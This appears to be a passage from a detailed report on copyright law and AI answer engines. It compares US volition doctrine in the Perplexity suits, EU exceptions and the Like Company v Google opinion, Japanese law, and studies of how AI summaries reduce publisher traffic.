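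Answer engines have two larger problems with Article 5. Writing an answer isn't onward transmission, and a company that keeps a page to write answers from it isn't storing it solely to make transmission more efficient. The DSA's recitals, which explain its provisions, mention "content adaptation proxies" as an example of caching. These programs might, for instance, shrink a page's images for a phone. But the recitals allow technical changes only if they preserve the integrity of the information, and a three-sentence summary of a long article doesn't. According to the recitals, the exemptions also don't cover information that the provider itself supplies.

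The DSA defines an online search engine as an "intermediary service", and it defines intermediary services as carrying, caching or hosting, but it does not specify which of the three a search engine is. The recitals leave that to a case-by-case assessment of how the service works technically. Search engines fit badly with both caching and hosting, because these concern information that a recipient of the service provides, and a search engine's crawler copies pages whose publishers may never have used the service.

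The definition does cover results "in any format", which could include a written answer. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large". The Commission was still assessing ChatGPT in early 2026. Google Search and Bing have had that status since 2023, and the Commission has treated AI features inside them as part of the service. In May 2024, for example, it demanded information from Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in Bing.

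Designation imposes duties, such as assessing risks and paying for audits, but gives no immunity from copyright claims. Designating ChatGPT search would commit the Commission to the view that it is some kind of intermediary service, and OpenAI could cite that view in court. A judge would still have to decide whether the copying in dispute meets the conditions of Article 5 or 6. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court has separately asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot's provider is the one reproducing a press article when a user's prompt leads the chatbot to display it.

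### Who makes the copy

American courts faced a similar question before section 512 existed. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology had posted church writings to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet access provider, automatically stored the posts on its computers for 11 days. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed. He wrote that although copyright law doesn't require intent, there should be "some element of volition or causation", and he compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public uses.

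Under the requirement lawyers call volitional conduct, a court asks whether the defendant's own conduct caused the copy. The term is misleading, because the defendant's state of mind doesn't matter.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit applied the idea to a remote video recorder. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes onto disks at its premises. When a customer chose a programme, the system made a separate copy for that customer. The court held that the customer made the copy, just as the owner of an ordinary video recorder would. It considered Cablevision's choice of channels too remote from the copying of a particular programme to change this. The court left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though somebody else made it.

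The Supreme Court gave less weight to automation in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna, recorded the broadcast the subscriber selected and streamed it seconds later. It argued that it only supplied equipment. Six justices held that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, because it closely resembled the cable companies Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two others, thought direct liability should depend on who chooses the content. He contrasted a video-on-demand service, which chooses its films, with a copy shop, whose customers bring their own originals.

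*Aereo* concerned public performance, not copying, and the majority stressed how much Aereo resembled cable television. The Second Circuit has continued to apply *Cartoon Network* since then. But Scalia's test, although more favourable to automated services than the majority's, would not obviously favour an answer engine, because the engine finds the pages it copies. Someone who asks it about heat pumps doesn't supply the original, as a copy shop's customer does.

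### Perplexity's motions

Perplexity first raised the defence against Encyclopædia Britannica in November 2025, calling the prompts behind Britannica's examples "atypical usage" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit*, 2025). It raised the same defence against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* in February 2026. The newspapers amended their complaints instead of replying, and Perplexity renewed its motion in April.

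Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies mainly on *Cartoon Network*. It argues that once a user enters a prompt, the engine retrieves material, combines it with the prompt and generates an answer without further human action. Perplexity built and configured the system, but Cablevision had also built its system and chosen what customers could record. The brief quotes a later Second Circuit case for the rule that only "the person who actually presses the button" is directly liable, but it does not cite *Aereo*.

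The newspapers' examples give this argument some force. Their prompts were requests for the first five paragraphs of an article, "exact passages", or the contents of a named article. Perplexity says the newspapers or their lawyers probably wrote these prompts. If whoever writes the prompt makes the copy, then a newspaper that asked for its own article copied its own property, and nobody infringed. Perplexity also objects that the newspapers have not alleged that anyone else uses the product this way.

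Perplexity also disputes the alternative claims. It argues that, after *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Vicarious liability applies to someone who controls an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, and Perplexity argues that the newspapers have not shown that it profits directly from infringing answers.

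If both arguments succeeded, a publisher could sue only individual users over the answers. Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, assumes that a claim based on knowledge and material contribution would remain available, but Perplexity's reading of *Cox* would rule it out.

The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity itself "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" the content behind its answers. They also cite Perplexity's encouragement to "skip the links" in support of their claims about users' infringement (MLex, *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI*, 2026). Britannica had made the related argument that copying inputs and generating outputs belong to one integrated system, so Perplexity can't isolate the last step and assign it to the user (MLex, *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims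 against Perplexity*, 2025).

CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). In August Perplexity asked the court to narrow that case too, again arguing that it isn't liable for automated responses to prompts (Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). Judge Loretta Preska is presiding over the CNN case and both newspaper cases. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on the volition argument in those cases or in Britannica's.

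Garhart, an intellectual property lawyer, expects the argument to fail at this stage. A Cablevision customer asked for a particular programme and got it, whereas Perplexity's user asks a question and the system selects and writes the response. That distinction seems right for ordinary questions, but it is less convincing when a prompt names an article and asks for its text, which is much like pressing "record".

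Saying that the machine did it doesn't help the company either. In the summer of 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal anti-hacking law, a person accesses a computer, not an AI agent. Masnick and Moody note in *Perplexity stories* that it is hard to work out which person. The anti-hacking law has its own tests, but judges in copyright cases must also choose between the user and the company. In Reddit's case over Google's search results, Judge Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself. His ruling concerned circumvention, so it doesn't settle who copies an article, but the publishers can cite it.

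### Copies that no user asked for

Whatever Preska decides about answers, the stored pages are a separate issue, and Perplexity treats them that way. Its motion doesn't challenge the newspapers' claim over crawling and indexing, which Perplexity disputes but describes as a claim about its own, "i.e., volitional", acts. The Chicago Tribune (2025) had pleaded the two stages separately, alleging that Perplexity copies articles into an "AI-First" index and then repackages them in its responses.

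Users don't trigger the copying that builds a standing index. PerplexityBot might copy the heat-pump tests in March, and the first question about them might come in June or never. *Cartoon Network* doesn't help much here, because Cablevision's system saved a lasting copy only after a customer had asked for that programme. The system also buffered every programme, requested or not, but the Second Circuit excused those copies because they were too brief, without holding that customers had made them.

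With a shared page cache, a user's question causes the fetch, but that user needs the page for only one answer, and the company decides to keep it for everyone else. In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), users of a fashion website had clipped photographs from other sites, and the Second Circuit revived a claim that the website had made extra copies no user requested. Perplexity quotes one judge's separate opinion in that case, but the result looks bad for anyone who keeps a page after answering the user who prompted the fetch.

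Live fetching fits the defence best. If a user pastes the magazine's address and asks a question, the user has chosen the work and triggered the only fetch. If the engine picks the page, the company is closer to MP3tunes, a music storage service that the Second Circuit found in 2016 could be directly liable. Perplexity itself cites MP3tunes as an example of a system that retrieved copyrighted material "without a specific user request".

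The same difference matters for answers. One user might ask for the first five paragraphs of the magazine's article and receive them. Another might ask which heat pumps work at minus 25 and receive a close paraphrase of the same paragraphs. The first answer copies more, but its user clearly ordered the copying. The second user wanted a recommendation and didn't know the answer would closely follow the magazine's text. This makes it hard for publishers to gather evidence, because the prompts that produce the most obvious copying also give the company its best argument that the user did it. If the engine saves the paraphrase and gives it to a third person, the company has chosen to keep and reuse the text, so blaming either user becomes harder.

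Even if Perplexity wins on volition, it could still owe a great deal of money, because a claim over the index could bring statutory damages for every registered article it copied, including those that never appeared in an answer. Perplexity would have to rely on fair use to defend against that claim.

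## European and Japanese law on retrieved and stored pages

The European Union has no general fair use defence, so copying the magazine's heat-pump tests without permission infringes copyright there unless the copying fits one of a fixed list of exceptions. Some of these might help an answer engine, but they limit how long a copy can be kept or what it can be used for, so storage matters more directly in Europe than in the United States. Legislators wrote them with browsers and data analysis in mind, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet applied them to an answer engine. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, was awaiting judgment in November 2026.

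### What counts as a copy

Article 2 of Directive 2001/29 (the InfoSoc Directive) lets authors authorise or prohibit "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Unlike American law, it doesn't require a copy to last for more than a transitory period. Verfassungsblog (2025), writing about AI training, argues that copying protected text into a system's memory for analysis usually counts as reproduction even if the system doesn't keep the text. On that view, fetching a page live makes a copy, just as storing it in an index does.

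The right also covers small parts of a work. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that eleven words from a newspaper article can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The magazine's remark that a heat pump "gave up with a clunk that woke the technician" might meet that standard. Splitting the stored article into passages of a few sentences therefore doesn't take it outside copyright.

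### The exception for temporary copies

Article 5(1) of the same directive exempts a copy that meets five conditions:

- It is **temporary**.
- It is **transient or incidental**.
- It forms an **integral and essential part of a technological process**.
- Its **sole purpose** is to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it between other people.
- It has **no independent economic significance**.

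A copy has to meet all five, and the Court of Justice reads them strictly because they cut into the author's right.

Infopaq, a Danish company, sent customers summaries of newspaper articles on subjects they had chosen. To find the articles, it scanned newspapers, converted the images to text, searched for keywords, and saved each keyword with the five words on either side, making an eleven-word extract. It then printed the extracts. The Court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the process deletes it automatically. The printouts failed this test because they lasted until somebody threw them away.

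The case came back to the Court, whose 2012 order is probably the most useful European precedent for answer engines. The Court accepted that writing the summaries was lawful in itself, so copies that helped Infopaq's staff write them could have a lawful purpose. Making the work more efficient did not give the copies independent economic significance. They would have it if they earned a profit beyond that from the lawful use, or if making them changed the article.

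An answer engine does much the same thing, using a language model instead of staff. If it fetches the heat-pump tests live, reports the temperatures in its own words and automatically deletes the page, it has a good claim to the exemption. If its answer follows the article sentence by sentence, the working copy no longer serves a lawful use, and the company may be liable for that copy as well as for the answer. The company could also lose the exemption by fetching the page from an illegal source. In *Filmspeler* (2017), the Court refused to exempt the temporary copies that a media player makes while streaming films from pirate sites.

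The operator of a shared page cache could cite *PRCA v NLA* (2014), a case about the monitoring service Meltwater, which AP sued in New York. A licensing agency for British newspapers wanted Meltwater's customers to pay for the copies their computers made when they read the service's reports online. The Court held that the copies on the screen and in the browser's cache were exempt. A cached copy can outlast the reader's visit, but the browser eventually replaces it automatically, and its only purpose is to let someone view the page. The Court added that the website's publisher already needed the copyright owners' permission, so readers didn't need separate permission.

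OpenAI and xAI also replaced their copies automatically in the tests by Chen and colleagues. But a browser's cache serves the person who opened the page, whereas an engine keeps the page for a separate purpose, which is to answer other customers without fetching it again. The directive's recitals include caching in the exemption, but on conditions much like those of the Digital Services Act's safe harbour, which answer engines have trouble meeting. A standing index would be even harder to fit within Article 5(1), because a lasting store of pages is hard to call temporary.

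### Text and data mining

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. A company can keep its copies only as long as the mining requires. Copyright owners can opt out, and for material publicly available online they can do so with a machine-readable notice.

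It is uncertain whether retrieving a page to answer a question counts as mining. An answer-engine company could say that its model analyses the heat-pump tests and generates information from them, and the definition isn't limited to patterns and trends. The magazine could reply that the model discovers nothing about the text and only passes on what it says. That reply is strong when one article answers the whole question, but weaker when someone asks how the ratings in forty magazines have changed over ten years. Even if Article 4 applies, it covers only copying and extraction, so it would not excuse an answer that makes the article available to the public.

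The limit on retention gives little guidance for a standing index. The company could say that it still needs the copy because someone might ask about the tests next year. If a court accepted that, the limit would hardly restrict an index.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar discussed the exception while advising the Court in *Like Company*. Advocates general propose solutions to cases before the judges decide them. According to the German trade article *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar considers robots.txt a common way to opt out of training and also accepts Google-Extended, a name that sites can list in robots.txt to refuse some of Google's AI uses. A statement in a site's terms could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

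If courts applied the same approach to retrieval, robots.txt could have a legal effect in Europe that Judge Stein ruled it does not have under American anti-circumvention law. A publisher wouldn't need to show that the file stops a crawler, because the opt-out would remove the exception that would otherwise make the copying lawful. But the opt-out would have to cover retrieval, and the new shared robots.txt signal covers only training.

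### The press publishers' right

Article 15 of the 2019 directive gives press publishers a right separate from the copyright in each article. Publishers established in the EU can authorise or forbid online services to copy their publications or make them available to the public. The definition of a press publication includes special-interest magazines, so the heat-pump magazine would qualify if it were based in the EU.

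The right does not cover hyperlinks, individual words, "very short extracts" or private, non-commercial use by individual readers. It lasts for two years from the January after publication, so tests that the magazine published in March 2026 would be protected under this right until the end of 2028. A standing index could keep them for longer, but the copyright in the article would still apply.

Szpunar had already examined the right in a case about Italian law. According to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, he said that it differs from ordinary copyright and is meant to set conditions for using publications and to give publishers a fair share of online services' revenue.

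### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including a free, advertising-funded site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to introduce freshwater dolphins into an aquarium at the lake. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court adviser*, recounts that a user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article had not mentioned a pool, and one with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

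The company sued Google in Hungary over the use of its articles in training and in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in the articles. According to the law firm William Fry, Google responds that any similarity was incidental or a hallucination. Google also argues that Gemini reached no "new public", since its users could have opened the article themselves. It relies on the exceptions for temporary copies and data mining as well.

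The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions. Two concern training, and Szpunar advised the Court not to answer them. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he doesn't regard training as an online use of a press publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had also described it as highly improbable that the alleged infringement came from training. Szpunar added that the mining exception generally permits training anyway.

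He took a different view of RAG, which he considers an online use of an article, so Article 15 applies. He also concluded that applying Article 15 to Gemini is consistent with territoriality, the principle that intellectual property rights apply only in the territory of the state or union that grants them.

### When copies made during retrieval infringe

Szpunar's opinion distinguishes the answer from the "technical reproductions" that an engine may make while producing it. Those copies are either legally relevant or free, depending on the circumstances. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish-language press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), two factors decide whether the engine's use of an article falls within the publisher's reproduction right.

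An answer engine can't access an article unlawfully, particularly by getting around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, that restricts access to the article or its extraction. The engine can report the article's facts, but it can't reuse the way the article expresses them so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

Either is enough, so an engine that got past the magazine's paywall could infringe even if it told the user only that a heat pump cut out at minus 28 degrees. American law, by contrast, treats circumvention and copyright infringement as separate wrongs.

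A lost visit does not by itself establish recognisable reuse. The close paraphrase of the magazine's paragraph is probably recognisable, and a user who has read it has little reason to open that part of the article. The purely factual version may make the page equally unnecessary, but it doesn't reuse the magazine's expression. A verbatim extract of two sentences does reuse the expression, but it may leave the user wanting the rest and might be short enough to fall outside Article 15. A short quotation is therefore more likely to be allowed under Szpunar's test than a thorough paraphrase.

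Neither factor covers how long the copy lasts. Both are easiest to apply to a live fetch, where one working copy leads to one answer. A page in a shared cache might contribute to forty-nine factual answers and one close paraphrase. A page in a standing index might never contribute to any, and it is hard to judge that copy without an answer to examine. The press release describes retrieving and reusing articles in real time, so a company that fills an index months in advance can't be confident that the same reasoning protects it.

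A paywall or a working bot check should count as an effective technical measure, but robots.txt alone probably doesn't, for much the same reasons that Stein gave in Ziff Davis's case. The magazine might therefore be able to use the file to opt out of mining but not to show that an engine's access was unlawful.

### Making available, consent and responsibility

Publishers can also prohibit services from making their articles available to the public. Szpunar would generally find that a chatbot infringes this right when its answers to questions about an article "systematically" reuse the article's expression to the same recognisable extent. One close paraphrase could infringe the reproduction right without making the article available. If the engine saved the paraphrase and served it to everybody who asked about the tests, the magazine could better argue that the reuse was systematic.

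Google argued that publishers implicitly consent when they leave their articles open to everyone, much as American courts have sometimes found an implied licence. According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Szpunar disagreed, reasoning that bots collecting pages for chatbots aren't fundamentally different from those indexing pages for search. Google uses the same bots for both, so a publisher that blocks them may harm its position in search results. Leaving them unblocked therefore doesn't show that the publisher agreed to the chatbot's use of its articles.

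That reasoning applies less well to OpenAI, since a publisher can refuse its separately named bots without disappearing from Google. But the objection in *Meltwater* to treating silence as permission would still apply.

Szpunar returned to the subject on 19 November 2026, in an opinion about a Belgian law on payments to publishers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that publishers can't invoke Article 15 against a service where they post their own articles. The right does apply when a service reuses an article that a publisher has already put online, which is a separate act. He also considers that states can require services to give publishers the information they need to work out a payment. A publisher must remain free to refuse the use or allow it without charge, and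 neither side can be forced into a contract.

The Hungarian court also asked who is responsible when a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article, as Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case against* explains. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken appropriate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. Under his approach, a company couldn't escape responsibility merely because its system responds automatically. He gives much less weight to the user's prompt than Perplexity does in its American cases.

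According to Cornelißen, Szpunar doesn't specify what the measures should be. Cornelißen suggests instructions not to quote, limits on the length of copied passages and comparisons with the original. Schrepel reports that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

Like Company may therefore have won several legal points without improving its own case. According to Rijo, Szpunar thought the dolphin summary did not appear to infringe. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, and its judges began deliberating only after he delivered it. Once they have interpreted EU law, the Hungarian court will have to apply their interpretation to the facts.

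### Objections from both sides

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for Google, but publishers also have reason to be disappointed. Szpunar acknowledges in his introduction that they fear summaries will replace their articles. His test would stop some of those summaries but would still let an engine give away all the magazine's measurements.

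Schrepel criticises the opinion's economics. Szpunar wrote that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel points out that this is hard to reconcile with what Szpunar said about consent. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion where Szpunar makes assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar cites no competition authority for any of the 34, although five have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

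Schrepel's criticism weakens Szpunar's claim that the two legal factors strike a fair balance, but it doesn't refute the factors themselves, because they don't depend on publishers having a strong bargaining position. How much it weakens the claim may depend on the publisher. A chatbot can get an election result from hundreds of newspapers, but if only one magazine has tested the Norvane 12 in a cold chamber, no other site can replace its measurements. The magazine would lose some of that advantage if a rival site republished the measurements, since anyone is free to use the facts.

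Before the opinion appeared, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics that no stakeholder funds or instructs, responded to the Hungarian court's questions in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. The *Comment* accepts that the publisher has a plausible complaint, but calls the reference "factually murky" and urges caution. It warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals from outside Europe supply AI as a service and creators are no better off. Szpunar's advice not to rule on training answers part of this concern, but his invitation to set a general test for retrieval doesn't, because the evidence about Gemini's use of Like Company's articles remains thin.

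*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that Google funded, makes the case for the engines. It argues that summaries which paraphrase articles within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. That seems right for the sentence or two that many questions require, but the argument does not obviously protect a paraphrase several paragraphs long. The study also argues that training is not in itself reproduction, whereas Szpunar considers that training involves copying and relies on the mining exception to make it lawful.

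*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) is more favourable to publishers. It argues that supplying AI outputs through a public interface may count as communicating a work to the public, which would make the provider liable for more than the copies on its servers.

### The three arrangements under EU law

Suppose the magazine's page is open to everyone and the engine states only its facts. The European rules would probably apply like this:

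| Rule | Live fetch | Shared page cache | Standing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction right | Covers the working copy | Covers the stored copy | Covers the stored copy |
| Exception for temporary copies | Probably applies if the system deletes the page automatically | Doubtful once the company keeps the page for other users | Very unlikely to apply |
| Exception for data mining | Applies only if retrieval counts as mining and the magazine has not opted out | Same, and the company must still need the copy for mining | Same, with greater doubt about how long the need lasts |
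| Szpunar's test for the press publishers' right | No infringement | Probably no infringement, if the test covers reuse | Unclear, especially for pages that no answer has used |

Deleting the page quickly therefore helps an engine more in Europe than under American fair use. The advantage disappears if the engine bypassed a paywall or closely copied the article's expression. The Like Company case concerns only the press publishers' right, so a judgment in Google's favour wouldn't directly decide whether an index infringes an author's copyright. It could still influence that question, because the reproduction right in Article 15 comes from the InfoSoc Directive.

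### Japan's newspapers against Perplexity

Three of Japan's largest newspapers sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. The Yomiuri alleged that the company had taken 119,467 of its articles between February and June that year, and sought about 2.17 billion yen. The Nikkei and the Asahi sued together later that month, each seeking 2.2 billion yen. They alleged that Perplexity had copied articles onto its servers despite their robots.txt files, used the articles in answers, and attributed incorrect information to their newspapers. They also wanted Perplexity to stop copying their articles and delete those it had stored.

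Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses or to let somebody else enjoy them. Enjoyment includes reading an article for what it says, but not analysing a million articles for patterns in their grammar. The exception has no fixed limit on how long someone can keep a copy, but it doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

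The purpose of an answer engine's store is therefore crucial. In March 2024, a Japanese government advisory body issued guidance that treats a RAG database as serving enjoyment if its purpose includes outputting the creative expression of the works in it. A company has a reasonable argument under Article 30-4 if it stores the heat-pump tests only to extract temperatures, but not if it stores them to produce close paraphrases, however long it keeps them.

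Article 47-5 may cover some stored copies that Article 30-4 doesn't. It permits search and analysis services to display minor parts of published works alongside their results, and to copy the works to prepare for this. Whether a part is minor depends on factors such as its length and its share of the work. The display must also be incidental to the service's results. A conventional search engine can therefore keep whole pages to show short extracts from them. An answer that closely paraphrases most of an article takes more than a minor part, and the paraphrase is the main thing the user receives.

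The implementing rules also require internet search services that rely on Article 47-5 to leave out pages whose publishers have refused collection through robots.txt or a similar signal. If the Nikkei and the Asahi prove that Perplexity ignored their refusals, the company may be unable to use Article 47-5 to defend either its extracts or the index behind them.

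## Publisher traffic, and payment for stored copies

Japan's newspapers are suing over copies, but most publishers earn their money from readers. An answer engine can cost the heat-pump magazine money in two ways. Someone who has read the answer may see no reason to open the article, so the magazine loses a chance to show advertisements or sell a subscription. Storage causes the second loss, because an engine that answers from a stored page sends the magazine's server no request to count or charge for.

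### Clicks on Google's results pages

Most of the good evidence on publishers losing readers concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has shown above its ordinary results in the United States since May 2024.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known figures in July 2025, using browsing records from about 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. spokes-wiki's *Pew Research — AI Overviews suppress clicks* reports that 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary in March 2025. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) reports that users clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

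Pew recorded what people did, which is better than asking them, but the searches with summaries were different from those without. Google chooses which searches get a summary, and people with a simple factual question may have clicked less even without one, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap between 8% and 15%.

An experiment can get around this problem. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered a plan to assign people at random to different versions of Google. They recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026, had them install a Chrome extension, and followed them for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews from the results page in real time for one group, while another group saw Google as usual.

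The two economists wrote in ProMarket that when an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, so the loss affected websites but not Google's advertising business. According to PPC Land, people who saw the overviews did not report a better experience.

This is the best evidence that the summaries themselves cause people to click less. But the sample was 1,065 volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones. The 39.8% also applies only to searches that produce an overview. If half of the magazine's search visitors came from such searches, it would lose about a fifth of its search traffic.

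### Half a million Wikipedia articles

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the loss from the publisher's side, using Wikipedia's monthly counts of the visits each article receives from search engines. It compares 499,927 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, over the five months before Google launched its AI summaries in the United States and the eight months after. Google had not yet made the summaries a default feature in Germany, so the German articles show what might have happened without them.

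Monthly search visits to the average English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 to 3,559. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8% over the same period, and AI Overviews in Germany can't have contributed to that fall. Dividing the share of English traffic that remained by the share of German traffic that remained gives a relative fall of 5.45%, which matches the researchers' estimate of the overviews' effect. A similar comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. Attributing the whole English fall to the overviews would make their effect look nearly three times as large.

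A fall of 5.45% amounts to about 100 million visits a month. It is much smaller than the experiment's 39.8%, mainly because it covers everyone who reached English Wikipedia from a search engine, including people who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, their visits would have fallen by roughly 14%, although Google was also extending the feature to other countries during those months. The data end in December 2024, so they don't cover Google's later expansion of AI search.

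Wikipedia may also be unusual, because its short factual articles are easy to summarise but AI Overviews cite it often. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another study in which Reddit communities received more comments after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit. A prominent citation can help a site that ranked low in ordinary results, but a site that used to rank first has more to lose.

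### News sites and other causes

Figures from news publishers are more alarming. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by their trade body, Digital Content Next, which found that the median publisher's visits from Google search fell by 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. This fall is harder to interpret because the survey had no comparison group like the German articles.

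Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years, so they can explain only part of the fall.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution. After May 2024, news sites lost both visits from search engines and direct visits, which don't depend on a search result. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have affected search traffic by itself.

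The same problem affects the widely repeated figure that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. UCLA Anderson Review cites the figure, which comes from the research firm SparkToro. It covers all searches, including those by people who only wanted a quick fact, such as the time in Tokyo, and would never have opened an article.

### Pages crawled for each visitor

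Cloudflare divides the number of pages that a company's bots request by the number of visitors the company sends back. *From Crawled to Published*, by Chen and colleagues, reports a ratio of about 5.2 to 1 for Google and more than 1,000 to 1 for the leading AI companies. TollBit found that AI search engines sent news sites and blogs about 96% less referral traffic. The *New York Times* used that figure in its suit against Perplexity, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). Cloudflare and TollBit both have a commercial interest in publishers' concern about AI traffic.

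The b bot count includes visits by bots that collect training data, which are unrelated to any question. The count of visitors can be too low, because some visits from phone apps arrive without the information that identifies where the reader came from. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 therefore doesn't mean that a thousand people read answers and only one clicked.

Storage also distorts the ratio. Suppose fifty people ask about the heat-pump tests and one clicks through. An engine that fetches the page for each person has a ratio of 50 to 1, while one that fetches it once and answers everyone from the copy has a ratio of 1 to 1, although the magazine gets one reader either way. A company could therefore improve its ratio by caching pages for longer.

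### What Google and Perplexity reply

Google argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, satisfy users and send them to helpful pages, which could increase both the total amount of searching and the traffic to publishers. Older research on news aggregators, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, gives this some support, since Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News became unavailable in Spain. However, Google News mainly gave people links to follow, whereas an overview can answer the question. In Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, people with overviews didn't search more often, though that may be too short a time for new habits to form.

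Perplexity has replied mainly with legal arguments. In the Dow Jones case, it said that it helps users find articles and sends them to the originals, that nobody can own facts, and that the law has always let search companies index the web. It mocked the publishers for claiming that "the sky is now falling", Bloomberg Government reports. Perplexity may be right about facts, but that is not evidence of how many of its users follow the links. An experiment like Agarwal and Sen's would be harder to run on Perplexity, because removing the answer from the page would make it a different product.

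### If engines stored nothing

Publishers would probably still lose nearly as many readers if engines deleted every page after using it, because an answer written from a live page can satisfy someone as well as one written from a stored page.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports this, although they did not design it to test storage. Their extension only hid the summary, and people who didn't see summaries clicked more. Google had crawled and indexed the same web for both groups, so storage can't explain the difference. Nobody appears to have run the opposite experiment, in which people see the same answers but the engine keeps no copies.

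A ban on shared page caches alone would mostly bring publishers more requests from bots. A complete ban on storage would have a larger effect, because an engine needs an index to find pages quickly. It would make answer engines slower, more expensive and presumably less popular, but it would also shut down ordinary search engines, which publishers want to keep.

In American copyright cases, the traffic studies bear on market harm, the fourth fair use factor, but they don't settle it, because they count every lost click, including those lost to answers that only reported facts. A publisher would have a stronger argument if it could show that close paraphrases reduce its visits more than purely factual answers do, which none of these studies tested. Some evidence of harm still matters. A group of authors lost to Meta partly because they failed to show market harm, according to Bloomberg Government.

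### Requests that never arrive

The second loss is harder to value. If the magazine lets bots read its page for free, it loses information that would help it negotiate a licence, such as how many people asked about heat pumps this week. Reuse reduces its income only if somebody has agreed to pay per request. In that case, answers written from a copy go unpaid because they don't appear in the magazine's log.

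The log can also overstate use, since xAI typically sends several requests for one question, and an engine may open several pages looking for leads and then use only one. Chen and colleagues suggest a header marking each request as essential or exploratory. They propose it to help overloaded servers decide which requests to serve first, but it could also help with billing if companies labelled their requests honestly.

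### What each payment scheme counts

**Pay per crawl**, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, lets publishers set a price for requests from bots. If a bot requests a page without agreeing to pay, it receives the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the page. Cloudflare sits between the bot and the publisher's server, so it can count requests without relying on the AI company, but it can't track what happens to the page afterwards.

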